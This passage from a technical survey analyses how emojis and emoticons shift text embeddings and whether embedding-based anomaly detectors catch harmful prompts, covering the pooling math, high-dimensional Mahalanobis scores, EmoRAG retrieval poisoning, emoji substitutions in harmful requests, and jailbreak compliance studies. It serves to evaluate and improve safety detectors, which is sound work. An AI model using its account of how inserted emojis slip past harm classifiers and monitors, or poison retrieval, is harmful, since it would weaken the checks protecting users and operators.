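Attention combines the token vectors, so an emoji can also change the vectors of the surrounding words. In an encoder such as EmbeddingGemma, an emoji anywhere in the text can change the vector of every word. In a chat model such as Llama, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so an emoji at the beginning can change the vectors of all the words after it, but an emoji at the end leaves the earlier vectors unchanged.

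With mean pooling, it is easy to calculate how much of the average comes from the emoji's own tokens. Suppose someone adds two emojis of three tokens each to a message of 20 tokens. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the average of the original token vectors and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ the average of the six emoji token vectors. If the other 20 vectors stay fixed, the new average is

$$\mathbf{p}'=\frac{20\,\mathbf{p}+6\,\bar{\mathbf{e}}}{26}=\mathbf{p}+\frac{6}{26}\,(\bar{\mathbf{e}}-\mathbf{p})$$

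The emojis account for 6 of the 26 tokens in the average, so the vector moves 23% of the way towards the emoji tokens. If $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ is 10 units from $\mathbf{p}$, the shift is 2.3 units. One three-token emoji after the ten-token hardwood question has the same share, 3/13. In a message of 200 tokens, the six emoji tokens would account for only about 3% of the average.

The other vectors usually do not stay fixed, because of attention. If $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is the average change in the 20 original token vectors, the full shift is

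$$\mathbf{p}'-\mathbf{p}=\frac{6}{26}\,(\bar{\mathbf{e}}-\mathbf{p})+\frac{20}{26}\,\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$$

The second term has the larger weight, so small changes in the words can matter as much as the emojis. If $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is 3 units long, the second term also comes to 2.3 units. The total shift is then 4.6 units if both terms point the same way and zero if they point in opposite directions. The 23% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. It is exact only in special cases, such as a chat model's internal states with both emojis at the end of the text.

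Last-token pooling instead takes the vector of a single token, so the emoji has no fixed share of the embedding, and its number of tokens has no direct effect. If the hardwood question ends with an emoji, the embedding comes from the emoji's last fragment instead of the question mark, though that vector still carries information about the question through attention. If the emoji comes earlier, the embedding still comes from the question mark, and the emoji can affect it only through attention. The emoji's effect is also limited to attention when the encoder adds an end marker to every text or a chat template adds closing tokens, because the last token is then never part of the emoji.

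The choice of pooling therefore matters most when an emoji comes at the end of a text, where people usually put it. In the tweets that *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* analyzes, only 13% of emojis come at the start, where an emoji can alter every later token in a chat model.

### How much meaning an emoji carries

Some of the shift is justified, because emojis carry meaning. In *Semantic Textual Similarity of Sentences with Emojis*, Debnath, Pinnaparaju and colleagues (2020) collected 4,000 pairs of tweets and had five people rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5. In some pairs, the second tweet was a copy of the first with its emoji replaced by one of the ten most popular emojis. The raters found these tweets very similar when both emojis expressed only a feeling, but much less similar when a feeling emoji replaced one that stood for a thing or an idea.

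Debnath and colleagues then trained three small neural networks to predict the ratings. In one, the correlation with human judgement was 0.26 to 0.27 with word vectors alone, about 0.33 with separate emoji vectors added, and 0.36 with word and emoji vectors trained together. In the other two, emoji vectors helped inconsistently and sometimes made the predictions worse. These encoders are long outdated, and a correlation of 0.36 is weak, so the human ratings are the more useful result. Reading emojis in context remained difficult for much newer models. *EMODIS* found a significant gap between large language models and people when the meaning of an ambiguous emoji depended on the surrounding text.

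### Beside a word, instead of a word, inside a word

If an emoji adds only a feeling to an otherwise unchanged text, the change in meaning may barely affect the distances between embeddings. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) tested eleven text encoders on positive and negative sentences. A simple classifier could predict sentiment from the embeddings with up to 91.3% accuracy, but sentiment changed their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) by only 0.003 to 0.064. The paper did not test emojis, which also add unusual tokens that may move the embedding for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Mahalanobis distance could also magnify a small change if ordinary texts vary little in the direction of that change.

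Replacing a word with an emoji removes the word's tokens and adds the emoji's. The shift in the embedding then depends on whether the encoder places the emoji near the word. Li and colleagues separately gave several chat models an emoji and its description, such as "OK hand", and compared the last-token vectors by cosine distance. This distance is one minus cosine similarity, so it equals 1 when two vectors are at right angles. For emojis without a skin tone, the average distance ranged from 0.61 in Gemma-2-9B to 1.00 in Qwen-2-1.5B. These figures probably overstate the difference in meaning, because they compare an emoji's last token with the last word of its description, and a chat model uses its last-token vector mainly to predict what comes next.

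Models built to produce embeddings may do better. Gong (2026), in *Geometric Patterns of Meaning*, plotted emojis and words from several encoders in two dimensions. In a multilingual version of Sentence-BERT, an encoder from 2019, the emojis were completely separate from the words. In Google's Gemini-001 and in Qwen3-8B, the two were mixed, and in Qwen3-8B the fire emoji was next to the word "fire". Replacing a word with an emoji could therefore change a text's embedding much more in one encoder than in another.

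Aluguvelly measured what such substitutions cost on a task that depends on meaning, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs based on image captions, he replaced an average of 3.2 words per example with related emojis:

| Model | Captions, words | Captions, emojis | Mixed genres, words | Mixed genres, emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 89.1% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
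| RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 85.1% | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 82.4% |

RoBERTa lost as much accuracy on the captions as ELECTRA, although its byte-level tokenizer keeps different emojis distinct. Aluguvelly attributes this to the byte fragments having no meaning for the model. That may be true of RoBERTa, but the small losses on the mixed-genre sentences show that fragmentation alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost. For GPT-4o-mini, he suggests that one replaced word matters more in a short caption than in varied text. Translating the emojis back into words before tokenization restored most of the lost accuracy.

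The remaining edit puts an emoji inside a word, which forces the tokenizer to split the word. Even if the vocabulary has a single token for "hardwood", the model receives two pieces with the emoji's tokens between them, and attention has to reconnect the pieces. *Broken Tokens?* gives some reason to expect that models can do this, since it found language models robust to unusual ways of splitting the same text. However, its tests changed only the splits and inserted nothing between the pieces. *Emoji Attack*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that emojis can lower the accuracy of models that judge whether a text is harmful.

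### Why a plot cannot give the distance

Cui and colleagues also examined the shift directly, using 100 pairs of a harmful request and a version with emojis in place of the sensitive words. For each text, they took the last token's vector at the model's last layer, then plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The plain requests and emoji versions appeared clearly separated.

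t-SNE identifies each point's close neighbours and then searches for a layout that keeps them together. Closeness depends on how crowded the region is, so the method spreads out dense groups and compresses sparse ones. The separation in the plot suggests that the emoji versions mostly had other emoji versions as neighbours, rather than the requests they came from. But the width of the gap doesn't measure distance in the embedding space. If neighbouring requests were 1 unit apart in that space, the plot could look much the same whether the emojis had moved each request by 3 units or by 30.

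The plot also leaves out the ordinary text that an anomaly detector would need for comparison. It compares harmful requests only with their own emoji versions, so it cannot show whether the emojis moved the requests towards ordinary text or away from it. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift may move requests outside the region that a model recognises as harmful. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require locating the region's boundary and measuring harmless messages with emojis as well.

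A distance in the original space would be more informative, provided it came with a scale, because typical distances differ between encoders. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.924 in the encoder DeBERTa and 0.111 in mpnet. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) deals with such differences by comparing the distance an edit causes with the average distance between unrelated queries. If an emoji moved a comment by a cosine distance of 0.05, that would be 66% of the average distance between two comments in DeBERTa but only 6% in mpnet.

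Text length can also affect embeddings. When the same comments grew from 10 to 150 words, their average similarity to one another rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in BGE, a third encoder, but hardly changed in mpnet. A ten-token emoji doubles the length of the hardwood question, so part of the resulting shift may come from the added length rather than the emoji itself. A control text with ten ordinary tokens added would help separate the two effects.

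### Emoticons in search queries

The largest published effects come from emoticons. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a database by comparing their embeddings with the query's, then gives them to a language model. Zhou and colleagues added five unrelated passages to databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, put the same emoticon in those passages and in the queries, and counted how many of the added passages appeared in the top five search results.

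The added passages took nearly every place in the top five results when the query contained the emoticon, and none when it didn't. Since there were five added passages to find, the F1 score equals their share of the top five. It was 0.96 to 0.99 for three smaller encoders, SPECTER, Contriever and CodeBERT, and 1.00 for four encoders with more than seven billion parameters, based on Qwen2 and Mistral. By default, each query contained eight copies of the emoticon, which can outnumber the tokens of a short question. But with Contriever, a single copy at the start of the query still gave an F1 above 0.92.

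The main results from Zhou and colleagues are search rankings, which do not directly measure how far the queries moved. They also define an embedding offset, one minus the similarity between the query with and without the emoticon, but use it to choose emoticons. When they plotted the queries along their two directions of greatest variation, ordinary queries were spread out and those with emoticons formed a compact cluster. The rankings show that a shared emoticon can outweigh the topic when two texts are compared by their embeddings. An anomaly detector, however, may compare a text containing an emoticon with a reference set in which no text contains it.

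Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect partly to rare tokens, whose vectors they describe as far from those of common tokens but close to one another. But when the query and the added passages contained different emoticons, the score fell to almost zero in all 21 combinations they tried. If emoticons simply moved every text into the same region, a query with one emoticon should also have retrieved passages with another.

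They also found that emoticons at the start of a text had a strong effect, while emoticons only at the end had little. They argue that this happens because a transformer records each token's position, so an insertion at the start changes the position of everything after it. This explanation fits Contriever, the encoder in that test, which assigns a vector to each absolute position. It fits the larger encoders less well, because Qwen2 and Mistral use relative positions, and shifting the whole question leaves the distances between its words unchanged. The scores of 1.00 also do not prove Zhou and colleagues' claim that size makes an encoder more sensitive. The larger encoders use the last token's vector, while Contriever averages the vectors of all tokens, and this could account for some of the difference.

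Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with six emojis, again with several copies in each text, and found them far less effective than emoticons. They suggest this is because emoticons are more complex and common emojis are already in the encoders' vocabularies. The second reason applies only to some encoders, since GPT-4o and Llama 3 split many emojis into several tokens, but the result is still a reason not to apply the emoticon figures to emojis.

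Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of detecting the altered texts. A perplexity test caught most of them only with many false alarms. A BERT classifier trained on about 1.5 million examples with and without emoticons reached 99.22% accuracy. Its positive examples were ordinary texts with emoticons inserted at random, so it learned to recognise emoticons and would presumably also flag a text with a friendly one.

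## When does an emoji-shifted text register as an anomaly?

A one-class detector scores a text by comparing its embedding with a reference set. It has no access to the text before the emoji was added, so the score doesn't measure how far the emoji moved the embedding. An emoji can move a text far from its original position without moving it away from ordinary texts, while a much smaller move in another direction can trigger an alarm.

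The two-dimensional reference set from earlier has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.2 along the vertical one. The detector raises an alarm at any Mahalanobis distance above 2.45, and the positions below that threshold form the benign region. The table gives an invented text for each of four outcomes.

| What the emoji does | Position before | Position after | Length of shift | Score | Outcome |
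|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a word and makes a harmless text harmful | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.6) | 0.4 | 1.0 → 3.0 | Correct alarm |
| Adds a smile to a harmless text | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 3.0 | 1.0 → 0.5 | No alarm |
| Replaces a word in a harmful text | (2, 0.6) | (2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 3.2 → 1.4 | Lost alarm |
| Adds an unfamiliar symbol to a harmless text | (2, 0) | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 → 2.7 | False alarm |

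The smile moves its text six times as far as the unfamiliar symbol does, but its score is half as high because the movement is along the horizontal axis, where ordinary texts vary a lot. The correct alarm and the false alarm both occur because a text moves out of the benign region, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

A text should stay inside the benign region only if it is harmless, but many harmful texts start there. When Ganguly and colleagues applied plain Mahalanobis distance to text embeddings, its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. These requests usually scored as less anomalous than safe prompts, so the detector rarely flagged them even without an emoji. An emoji that pushed such a request outwards could help the detector catch it, though for a reason unrelated to harm. On six sets of toxic and hateful text the AUROC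 was 0.62 to 0.73, so more of those texts start outside the region, and an emoji could move them into it.

Cui and colleagues suggested that emojis move a request out of the region of embedding space that a model recognises as harmful. That would be enough for a classifier trained on harmful examples to miss the request. A one-class detector would still flag it unless it landed among ordinary texts, and much of that space contains neither harmful nor ordinary texts.

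### Why a large shift can stay hidden

In the earlier 768-dimensional example, ordinary variation hid a shift of five standard deviations. To calculate how often this happens, rescale the embeddings so that the reference set has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The Mahalanobis distance is then the plain length of the rescaled vector $\mathbf{w}$. If an emoji adds a displacement $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the squared score becomes

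$$\lVert\mathbf{w}+\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2+2\,\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}+\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2$$

The calculation needs three assumptions:

- The reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, and the detector knows its mean and covariance exactly.
- The text was an ordinary one before the edit.
- The emoji adds the same displacement to every text, whatever the text is about.

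In 1,024 dimensions, $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ then follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 1,024 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2048}\approx 45$. Its 95th percentile is just under 1,100, so a threshold there gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

Suppose the displacement is five standard deviations of the reference set in that direction. The last term of the formula then adds 25, and the middle term averages zero with a standard deviation of 10. The mean score of the shifted texts is therefore only 1,049, and about 14% of them exceed the threshold, compared with 5% before the edit.

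Adding the emoji changes a text's anomaly score by 25, give or take 10, so the score rises in more than 99% of cases. But a text with the emoji outscores a random other text without it only about 65% of the time. An experiment that compared each text with the same text without the emoji would therefore show a very consistent effect, but a detector with a fixed threshold would still miss most of the shifted texts.

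The same 5-unit displacement becomes harder to detect as dimensions are added:

| Dimensions | Mean squared score, ordinary texts | 95% threshold | Shifted texts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 | 96% |
| 100 | 100 | 124.3 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,099.6 | 14% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,246 | 9% |

The displacement adds 25 to the mean score in every row, while the standard deviation of the ordinary scores grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, the mean score of the shifted texts reaches the threshold at a displacement of about 8.7 units, where the detector flags roughly half of them. It catches 95% at about 12.6 units. The required displacement grows only with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, so sixteen times as many dimensions roughly double it.

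A detector that measured only the direction in which the emoji moves the text would face the one-dimensional problem and catch nearly everything, but it is difficult to know that direction in advance. There is some evidence that useful directions exist. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026) studied SONAR, an encoder with a matching decoder that turns a sentence's vector back into text. They found that certain dimensions are sensitive to perturbations and can indicate when decoding will go wrong. They did not look for harmful text, but their result suggests that a few dimensions can carry a signal that the total distance would dilute.

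Detection also depends on the direction in which the emoji moves the text relative to the mean. A typical text in 1,024 dimensions lies 32 units from the mean, and the threshold is 33.2. A 5-unit shift straight outwards raises the distance to 37, so the detector flags the text, while the same shift straight inwards lowers it to 27, less than for almost any ordinary text. A shift unrelated to the text's position is nearly at right angles to the line from the mean, so it raises the distance only to 32.4, which is below the threshold. Under the third assumption, this last case is by far the most common.

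### How real embeddings depart from the ideal

The Gaussian assumption poorly describes at least some real embeddings. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, embedded 5,000 images and their captions with CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space. They rescaled the embeddings as above and measured the length of each vector, then did the same with artificial Gaussian data that had the same mean and covariance. The lengths of the caption vectors had a standard deviation of 8.09, compared with 1.01 for the Gaussian data. A threshold that would flag 5% of the Gaussian data flagged 36.5% of the captions.

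Setting the threshold on held-out texts corrects the false-alarm rate but does not restore the lost sensitivity. In CLIP's 768-dimensional embeddings, a 5-unit displacement at right angles adds about 0.45 to a typical distance. That is small compared with a standard deviation of 1 and would be practically invisible with one of 8. The 14% in the ideal calculation may therefore well be optimistic for a displacement of this length.

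Ahnouch and Elaachak also explain where the extra variation comes from. The 67 strongest directions account for 69% of the squared length of the caption vectors before rescaling, but only 9% afterwards. The score therefore depends mainly on hundreds of directions in which captions barely vary. An unusual input tends to be far from the average in many of these directions, and for images this tendency closely tracked an independent measure of how isolated an input was from its neighbours. If the same is true of chat messages, an emoji is most likely to trigger an alarm on a text whose topic had already put it close to the threshold.

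The figure of 5 units is therefore uncertain. A small movement in the original embedding space can be 50 standard deviations long if it runs along a direction in which the reference set hardly varies. An emoji made of rare byte fragments could plausibly cause such a movement, and ordinary variation would not hide it. The calculation gives the chance of an alarm for a displacement of known length, but it does not tell us how long the displacement from a real emoji is.

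The evidence about the Gaussian shape also conflicts. Ganguly and colleagues confirmed the thin shell on a set of safe prompts whose distances closely matched the Gaussian prediction, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in a plot of observed against predicted quantiles. Their embeddings came from a text encoder rather than CLIP, so they may be closer to Gaussian than CLIP embeddings are. But $R^2$ measures how straight such a plot is, and distances with several times the predicted spread can also fall on a straight line.

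A matching average is even weaker evidence. Ahnouch and Elaachak point out that if a developer calculates the covariance and the scores from the same texts, the average squared distance equals the number of dimensions for any distribution. None of their six encoders was a dedicated sentence encoder, so the size of the departure in a typical prompt detector is still unknown.

### Emojis in the reference set

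Whether a friendly message triggers a false alarm depends heavily on whether the reference set contains similar messages. Suppose an emoji moves every text by $m$ along one direction, in which texts without it have standard deviation $s$. If a share $q$ of the reference texts contain the emoji, they pull the mean towards themselves and widen the measured spread. A new text with the emoji then lies, on average,

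$$\frac{(1-q)\,m}{\sqrt{s^2+q(1-q)\,m^2}}$$

standard deviations from the mean along that direction. With $m=10$ and $s=1$, the result is 10 if no reference text has the emoji. It falls to 7.0 if 1% do, to 4.0 if 5% do and to 1.9 if 20% do. In the ideal 1,024-dimensional case, the detector would flag about 69% of texts with the emoji when the reference set has none, 28% when 1% of the reference texts have it and 9% when 5% do.

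Including a few hundred ordinary messages with emojis in a reference set of 10,000 could therefore prevent most of these false alarms. Instruction datasets such as Dolly probably contain far fewer emojis than chat messages, so a detector built only on such datasets is more prone to false alarms. The emojis also have to be reasonably similar to the ones users send. If a heart and a warning sign shift a text's embedding in different directions, reference texts with hearts will do little to prevent a false alarm on a message with a warning sign.

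The wider spread also applies to harmful texts. A harmful text that stood out only because of its emoji will pass once the emoji is familiar, but this is no real loss because the alarm had nothing to do with the harm. It is more serious if the emoji brings the text close to harmless ones, and a nearest-neighbour detector is particularly vulnerable to this. If a shared emoji could outweigh the topic, as emoticons did in Zhou and colleagues' searches, the nearest neighbours of a harmful text with a heart would be harmless texts with hearts, and its score would be low. Emojis were much less effective than emoticons in those searches, so this is a possibility to test rather than an expected result.

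As with the rare beekeeping questions, a nearest-neighbour detector needs at least $k$ reference texts that contain an emoji before the emoji can look normal.

### Text length

Mean pooling can pull a text inwards. In the earlier example of six emoji tokens added to a message of 20 tokens, the new average consists of 20/26 of the old one and 6/26 of the emoji tokens' average. Write $\mathbf{w}$ for the message and $\mathbf{e}$ for the emoji tokens' average, both rescaled as before. If attention leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged and $\mathbf{e}$ is unrelated to the message, the expected squared score is

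$$\left(\tfrac{20}{26}\right)^2\times 1024+\left(\tfrac{6}{26}\right)^2\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2\approx 606+0.053\,\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2$$

The message's own deviation from the mean shrinks, so its contribution to the score falls from 1,024 to 606. The emoji tokens must lie about 89 units from the reference mean to offset this loss, and about 96 units to bring the expected score up to the threshold. A typical whole message lies 32 units from the mean. Averages of a few tokens vary more than averages of many, so a rare emoji could reach 89 units, but a common one could easily lower the score.

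In this calculation, the displacement an emoji adds depends on where the text started, rather than being the same for every text, and part of it always points inwards. In practice, attention and scaling to length 1 would change the numbers again.

The same mechanism operates in text without emojis, because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. This could explain why length affected similarity in the encoder BGE, though it had almost no effect in mpnet. A detector that adds up token scores instead of averaging token vectors reacts to length differently, because every extra token changes the total, even if its vector is ordinary.

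*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows how much text length can distort a test. One of its scores, which summarise how a small language model's internal states change from layer to layer, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530, barely better than chance. Another score, a Mahalanobis distance on nine such features, hardly changed (0.828 and 0.848), so length affects some scores much more than others. Matching also removed 70% of the valid messages, so the matched and unmatched results describe somewhat different samples. A text with emojis could likewise score higher than its plain version only because it has more tokens.

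Saghir also shows how a group of texts can move away from the reference set as a whole while its members score as more normal. The average squared distance of a group is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big]=\underbrace{(\boldsymbol{\nu}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\mathbf{P}(\boldsymbol{\nu}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{distance of the group's centre}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{C})}_{\text{spread within the group}}$$

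Here $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ and $\mathbf{C}$ are the group's mean and covariance, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the reference mean, and $\mathbf{P}$ is a stabilised inverse of the reference covariance. For a set of hateful tweets, the centre term was 0.38 higher than for ordinary tweets, but the spread term was 2.08 lower. The hateful tweets therefore scored as less anomalous on average, with an AUROC of 0.444. The features did contain information about hate, since a simple classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached 0.644.

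Ironic tweets gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.435 against non-ironic ones. Adding the same emojis to many texts could also push the AUROC below chance, because mean pooling would pull the texts' embeddings towards the emoji tokens and closer together, but Saghir did not test this. The reversal was not general, since the AUROC was clearly above chance in five of ten further datasets and inconclusive in the other five.

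### Which layer registers which anomaly

When a detector uses a model's internal states, the developer also has to choose a layer. The clearest evidence that this choice determines what counts as anomalous comes from older models. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted the same Gaussian as in Li's later thesis at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three twelve-layer language models from 2018 and 2019. They scored each sentence by summing its tokens' scores.

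The test sentences came in pairs, one normal and one anomalous. A grammatical anomaly was a wrong word form ("the boy eat the sandwich"). A semantic anomaly combined words that do not fit together ("the house eats the sandwich"). A commonsense anomaly described something possible but odd ("the customer served the waitress"). For each of twelve sets of pairs, Li and colleagues measured how much higher the anomalous sentence scored at each layer.

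In RoBERTa, grammatical anomalies raised the score from layers 3 and 4 onwards, and semantic anomalies mostly from layer 9. Commonsense anomalies did not clearly raise it at any layer. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical anomalies raised the score. However, one semantic set behaved like the grammatical sets in RoBERTa, and several sets had fewer than 100 pairs.

RoBERTa can have information about a commonsense oddity that the Gaussian score does not reflect. On one set of 120 pairs, in which the odd sentence named an unlikely person for the situation, the Gaussian score was right in 48.5% of cases, no better than guessing. When Li and colleagues hid the critical word and compared the two candidates, RoBERTa gave the normal one a higher probability in 93.9% of the pairs they could test this way. A model can therefore distinguish two texts well without placing the odd one further from ordinary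 text.

The lowest layers are probably the most prone to false alarms on emojis, because a token's score there depended strongly on its rarity, with frequent tokens near the centre of the Gaussian and rare ones at the edge. This link weakened in higher layers, so a rare emoji after a harmless question could stand out at layer 2 and look much more ordinary at layer 11. An emoji that replaces a word and makes the sentence nonsensical would be more likely to register in the higher layers. An emoji that gives a sentence a second, sensible meaning, such as the ambiguous bomb emoji, resembles the commonsense anomalies and might not register in any layer. These are inferences, because the test sentences contained no emojis.

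*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that no layer is universally best, though it tests other anomalies, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2, so the proposed detector monitors all layers. It takes the difference between successive layers' vectors at the last token, scores each difference with a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, and combines the results into one score.

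The most informative changes were in dimensions that hardly vary during normal use, consistent with the CLIP result that such dimensions dominate a Mahalanobis score. Their influence on the score helps detect triggers that disturb the model's processing, but it could just as well raise the score of text containing an unfamiliar but harmless emoji.

The choice of encoder matters at least as much as the choice of layer. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared many vision models and found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varied widely with the model's training data and fine-tuning. Performance tracked how the variance of the ordinary data is distributed over directions and how many dimensions the data occupy locally. Both properties can be measured without examples of anomalies. The finding has yet to be shown for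 text, but it is a reason not to assume that one encoder's results on emoji-shifted text carry over to another.

With most encoders, distance-based scores may miss some changes in meaning. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for anomaly detection with embeddings, compares embedding-based detectors with language models that judge each text directly. The detectors did better on most datasets, but the language models did better on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, where normal and anomalous texts differ in sentiment. *Text-ADBench* attributes this to embedding-based detectors being less sensitive when a difference in meaning is not clearly reflected in the geometry of the embeddings. An emoji that only turns a friendly remark into a sarcastic one would create this kind of difference.

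### The missing direct test

Scoring matched texts with and without emojis would test these predictions about how an emoji affects an anomaly score. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with an embedding-based anomaly detector. The nearest studies either use another kind of detector or measure something else.

*Broken-Token* (2025) compares original prompts with obfuscated versions, using 19,816 examples for each of five types of obfuscation, and separates the two very clearly. The design is right for this question, but the filter counts characters per token instead of measuring distance between embeddings, and none of the five types uses emojis. Such a filter would probably react to emojis whatever their purpose. The hardwood question has about 5.3 characters per token, and a single three-token emoji at the end would lower that to about 4.2.

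Two studies from 2026 use emojis, but they measure how chatbots answer. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, August 2026) tested four open models on 50 harmful prompts containing emojis. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each produced restricted content for 10% of the prompts, Llama 3 8B for 6% and Qwen 2 7B for none. Since 10% is only five of the 50 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

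The study did not test the same prompts without emojis, so it cannot show that the emojis made any difference. The reported compliance rates are also hard to reconcile with their definition. Gopinadh counts every answer without restricted content as compliant, which should give 90% for both Gemma and Mistral, but he reports 66% and 88%. These figures also don't show whether the prompts' embeddings were unusual, since a chatbot can refuse a prompt that an anomaly detector would pass or answer one that the detector would flag.

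In October, Maddula (2026) added the missing comparison in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, testing five open models on 300 harmful requests in plain form and again with emojis. The models gave harmful help in 22.9% of plain cases and 20.3% of emoji cases, and almost never misunderstood either form.

The averages combine opposite trends. Mistral 7B's rate of harmful help rose from 91.0% on the plain requests to 98.7% on the emoji versions. The other four models together gave harmful help in 70 of 1,200 answers to the plain requests but only 8 of 1,200 to the emoji versions. Emojis therefore do not consistently weaken refusals, and their effect on a model's answers would be a poor guide to their effect on an anomaly score.

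Maddula's 300 pairs could supply the harmful half of a detector test. However, the emoji versions also rephrase each request as a question, which could move the embedding by itself, so the test would not isolate the effect of the emoji. The dataset also has no harmless requests, so it could show how often a detector catches or misses harmful requests but not how often it flags harmless ones that contain emoji.

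## How well do the detectors find harmful prompts in published tests?

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly et al., ICLR 2026) is one of the largest published tests of a one-class detector on harmful text. Its detector, T3, separates some harmful texts from safe ones almost perfectly and others hardly better than chance. Much of this variation probably comes from which safe texts the harmful ones are compared with and which other texts T3 scores at the same time.

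### Four measures of a text's neighbourhood

T3 embeds each text with three general-purpose encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2). For each encoder, it calculates four measures that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) used to detect unusual images. All four use a ball around each text, meaning everything within the distance to that text's $k$-th nearest neighbour. For a reference text, neighbours come from the reference set; for a new text, they come from the other new texts in the same batch.

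- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by $km$, where $m$ is the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference text lies inside the new text's ball, and 0 otherwise.

(The names come from research on image generators. Precision and recall mean something else when people evaluate classifiers.)

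Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, $k$ is 1 and the five reference texts are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ball around each reference text has a radius of 1. A new text at 2.4 is inside the balls around 2 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/5. If the nearest other new text is at 1.5, the ball around 2.4 has a radius of 0.9 and contains the reference texts at 2 and 3, so its recall is also 2/5. Its coverage is 1.

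To find out which values are normal, the program splits the reference set into halves, treats one half as new texts and calculates their measures against the other. It then fits the Gaussian mixture or one-class SVM to the results. A text's anomaly score is how poorly its twelve numbers fit that model. Unlike an ordinary distance, the score can be high for a text in an unusually dense region as well as for one in an empty region.

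### From near-perfect to near chance

Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 on about 40,000 safe texts and tested both versions on toxic posts and harmful requests. They also applied two of the older scores, k-nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance, directly to text embeddings. OffensEval and Davidson contain tweets, Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, and the other six datasets contain prompts. The FPR@95 values come from the paper, with the mixture listed first and the SVM second.

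| Test set | T3 mixture, AUROC | T3 SVM, AUROC | T3, reported FPR@95 | k-nearest neighbours, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% / 2.0% | 0.803 | 0.726 |
| Davidson | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.7% / 3.5% | 0.772 | 0.629 |
| Civil Comments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 20.8% / 17.2% | 0.800 | 0.623 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% / 17.3% | 0.425 | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 53.6% / 45.4% | 0.672 | 0.536 |
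| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67.0% / 58.5% | 0.560 | 0.415 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 59.0% / 68.0% | 0.379 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% / 87.6% | 0.221 | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% / 87.6% | 0.450 | 0.229 |

T3 did far better on offensive tweets than on most harmful requests, which are what a chatbot's operator would want to catch. The SVM version is ahead on five of the nine test sets and the mixture version on four, and a developer with no harmful examples could not tell in advance which to use. Quoting the better result for each set, such as the mixture's 15.8% on AdvBench and the SVM's 45.4% on JailbreakBench, therefore makes T3 look somewhat better than either version is on its own.

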